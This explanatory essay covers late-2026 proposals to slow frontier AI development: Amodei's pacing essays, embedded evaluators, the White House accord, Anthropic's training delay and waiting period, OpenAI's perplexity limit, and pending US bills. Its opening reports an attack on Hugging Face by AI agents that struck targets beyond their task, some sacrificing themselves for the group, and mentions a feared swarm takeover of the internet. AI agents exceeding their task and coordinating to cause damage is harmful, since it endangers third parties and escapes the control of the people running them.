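Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, mainly because AI was now speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face worried him. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some had sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

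He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

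Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay the same day. Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also accepted that a greater focus on safety would have a downside (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*).

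This is the best evidence from 2026 for the view that rivals can agree. One company went first, and within hours a major competitor promised to follow. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. But letting evaluators in does not slow a company down, so matching this step was fairly easy. Evaluators can monitor restraint only if the company is already exercising some. Amodei cites the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. Bank supervisors answer to the state, however, and evaluators would be weaker if the company could choose and dismiss them.

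The step that would slow AI down is harder, partly because of competition law. Amodei wants the US government to give the companies a waiver, but Constantin notes that they have nobody to ask for one in Europe. Even with a waiver, the companies would have to agree on a limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to his employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to accept the same one.

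### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the meeting. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, independent outside audits and board supervision.

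None of the four limits how fast a company can develop AI. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the White House was considering giving it legal force. At the same event, Trump also backed building more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

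The accord might still be useful. Outside audits could let the companies see some of what they couldn't see about each other before, and a signatory would find it harder to refuse a later law with the same requirements. But the accord is a poor result for anyone who hoped that government would provide the missing authority. The companies' own scientists had asked for help with slowing down, and the one government with legal power over all six companies responded with voluntary rules for how the companies should supervise themselves.

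### China's position

The United States and China also made some progress. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) applauds these steps. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it does not commit either country to any restraint.

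China's government set out its general position on AI in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It wants AI to remain under human control and supports international cooperation on the risks. It also opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI, and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither the initiative nor Li's proposal included a promise to slow down.

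This leaves the two sides far apart, because Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Those controls keep advanced chips out of China, the kind of measure Beijing objects to. If the United States gave them up before an agreement, it would shorten the lead that makes pacing feasible. But to China, an offer to slow down together while the United States restricts its access to chips looks like an offer to stay behind. The two governments could perhaps trade looser export controls for a slowdown, but that would be a bargain about who is ahead, which Friedman thinks Plan A avoids.

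### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic was in effect doing what its 2023 policy had required, but this time it could reverse the decision at any time.

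Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, however, cites the AI Futures Project's model, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low, but even ten times that would be less than six weeks.

Both can be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so by January it may have better methods to use in that run. A delay can also set one company back by more than it sets back the world. Suppose Anthropic would have finished a model on 1 March and a rival will finish an equally capable one on 15 March. If Anthropic instead finishes six weeks late, on 12 April, it falls four weeks behind the rival, but the world gets such a model only two weeks later than it otherwise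 would have.

Anthropic also started an experiment that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project estimated how both waits would affect two milestones, assuming the waits continued throughout the period of rapid progress.

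| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, from forecasters who want AI to slow down much more. Still, in their estimates, a short wait that applies to every new model delays AI more than a longer delay to a single training run. Lifland would make the wait longer, and would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than act only once a model crosses a danger threshold.

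A reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Other readers replied that a fake pause would destroy trust for little gain, and that someone inside the company would probably expose it. Evaluators embedded in the company could answer the question if they had the right to publish what they found.

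The industry as a whole did not noticeably slow down. On 18 November, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic can spend the money on safety as well as faster development, but its new shareholders presumably expect it to grow.

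### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI published its own essay the day Amodei announced the delay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and that a company be required to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

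One proposal was to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Under a shared limit, no company could go below a set perplexity without proving that its safeguards were adequate.

One weakness is that perplexity mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining. According to Pachocki, reinforcement learning taught OpenAI's models to reason at length. A company might therefore stay within the limit while making its models much more capable in other ways.

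Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These missing details correspond to the boundaries, monitors and penalties that Ostrom found in lasting institutions. Altman and Brockman also wrote, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their proposal still goes further than the July statement, because it concerns a limit rather than the tools for setting one. But OpenAI did not offer to match Anthropic's delay, and no other rival seems to have done so in the first days of December.

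### Who gains, and who decides

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules would protect their lead. A company with billions of dollars can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a start-up, and a joint slowdown would let the leaders spend less on competing with each other. Economists would call rivals in another industry a cartel if they agreed to improve their products more slowly.

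Some details of Amodei's proposals count against the suspicion that his company is trying to capture its regulator. A company trying to do that would usually want one weak federal law that replaced state laws and protected it from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he thinks complying with it should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

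Motives also matter less if someone can enforce the rule. Hardin's taxpayers can support compulsory taxes for selfish reasons and still have to pay them. If waiting periods make AI safer, it does not matter much that they also suit Anthropic. The danger is that the companies will write rules that require them to change little, and that people will then treat the problem as solved.

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which is that the best safety practices so far are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei's strategy, which Amodei calls a race to the top, is for Anthropic to show that careful practices can succeed so that its rivals copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies soon become more interested in it. This social norm carries a penalty, because careless companies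 lose talented people. But the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic is speeding up the race in exchange for safety measures that will not be enough.

Pacing also raises the question of who has the right to set the speed. If five or six American companies agree on one, they decide when everyone else gets new medicines and faces new dangers. Supporters of pacing can reply that a few companies already decide this when they race, without asking anyone. Altman and Brockman say that society must determine how far AI should surpass people, and Amodei wants more time for public debate. None of them says how people outside the United States would take part, and a law passed by Congress would not give those people a vote.

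### Pressure from outside

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. These goals are compatible only if the US lead is long enough or other countries slow down too. Gallup did not ask what people would give up, so the survey is weak evidence that they would support a slowdown that hurt their savings.

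In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence. They are also not collective restraint, because a company that one town rejects can build in another. Still, if enough places refused, they would slow AI down whatever their reasons. The slowdown would be mainly in the United States, where people worried about the lead over China least want one.

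Congress is considering stronger measures. Amodei's November essay proposes that a federal law should require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing, admit embedded evaluators, observe a speed limit on self-improving AI and pace the frontier. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator with some power to block dangerous models:

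- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this power, but would not itself set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

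None of them is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to pacing, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. His earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

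### What would count as real restraint

We can judge whether any of these steps amounts to collective restraint by asking what the company or government gave up, whether its rivals took the same step, and whether outsiders could verify it.

| Step | Advantage given up | Did rivals match it? | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | No | Hardly |
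| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | OpenAI promised to | Yes, which is their purpose |
| White House accord | Very little | Six companies signed | Partly, through outside audits |
| Anthropic's delay in November | At least six weeks on one model | Not by early December | Perhaps, through its evaluators |

Rivals took the same steps only when those steps required little sacrifice. Both people who expect competition to decide the outcome and people who think only an authority can hold rivals back would have predicted this. It does not refute the view that rivals can agree to slow down, because the companies had been discussing a joint slowdown for less than three months and may have had no legal right to arrange one. The pauses were also too short to show whether opponents of restraint are right to expect that a country that slows down will lose its lead.

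The next few months could provide better evidence. If a rival releases a stronger model in January and Anthropic's safeguards are still not ready, Anthropic will have to choose between its standards and its competitive position. Continuing to wait would be a clear case of restraint. The case would be clearer still if OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same waiting period before using new models for research, and embedded evaluators at all three companies confirmed that they were keeping to it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Aguirre's view that staying in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". A waiting period shared by all three companies and repeated for each new model would at least go further than that.

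Even that would do little about gradual disempowerment, since all these steps concern how companies develop AI and not how everyone else uses it.
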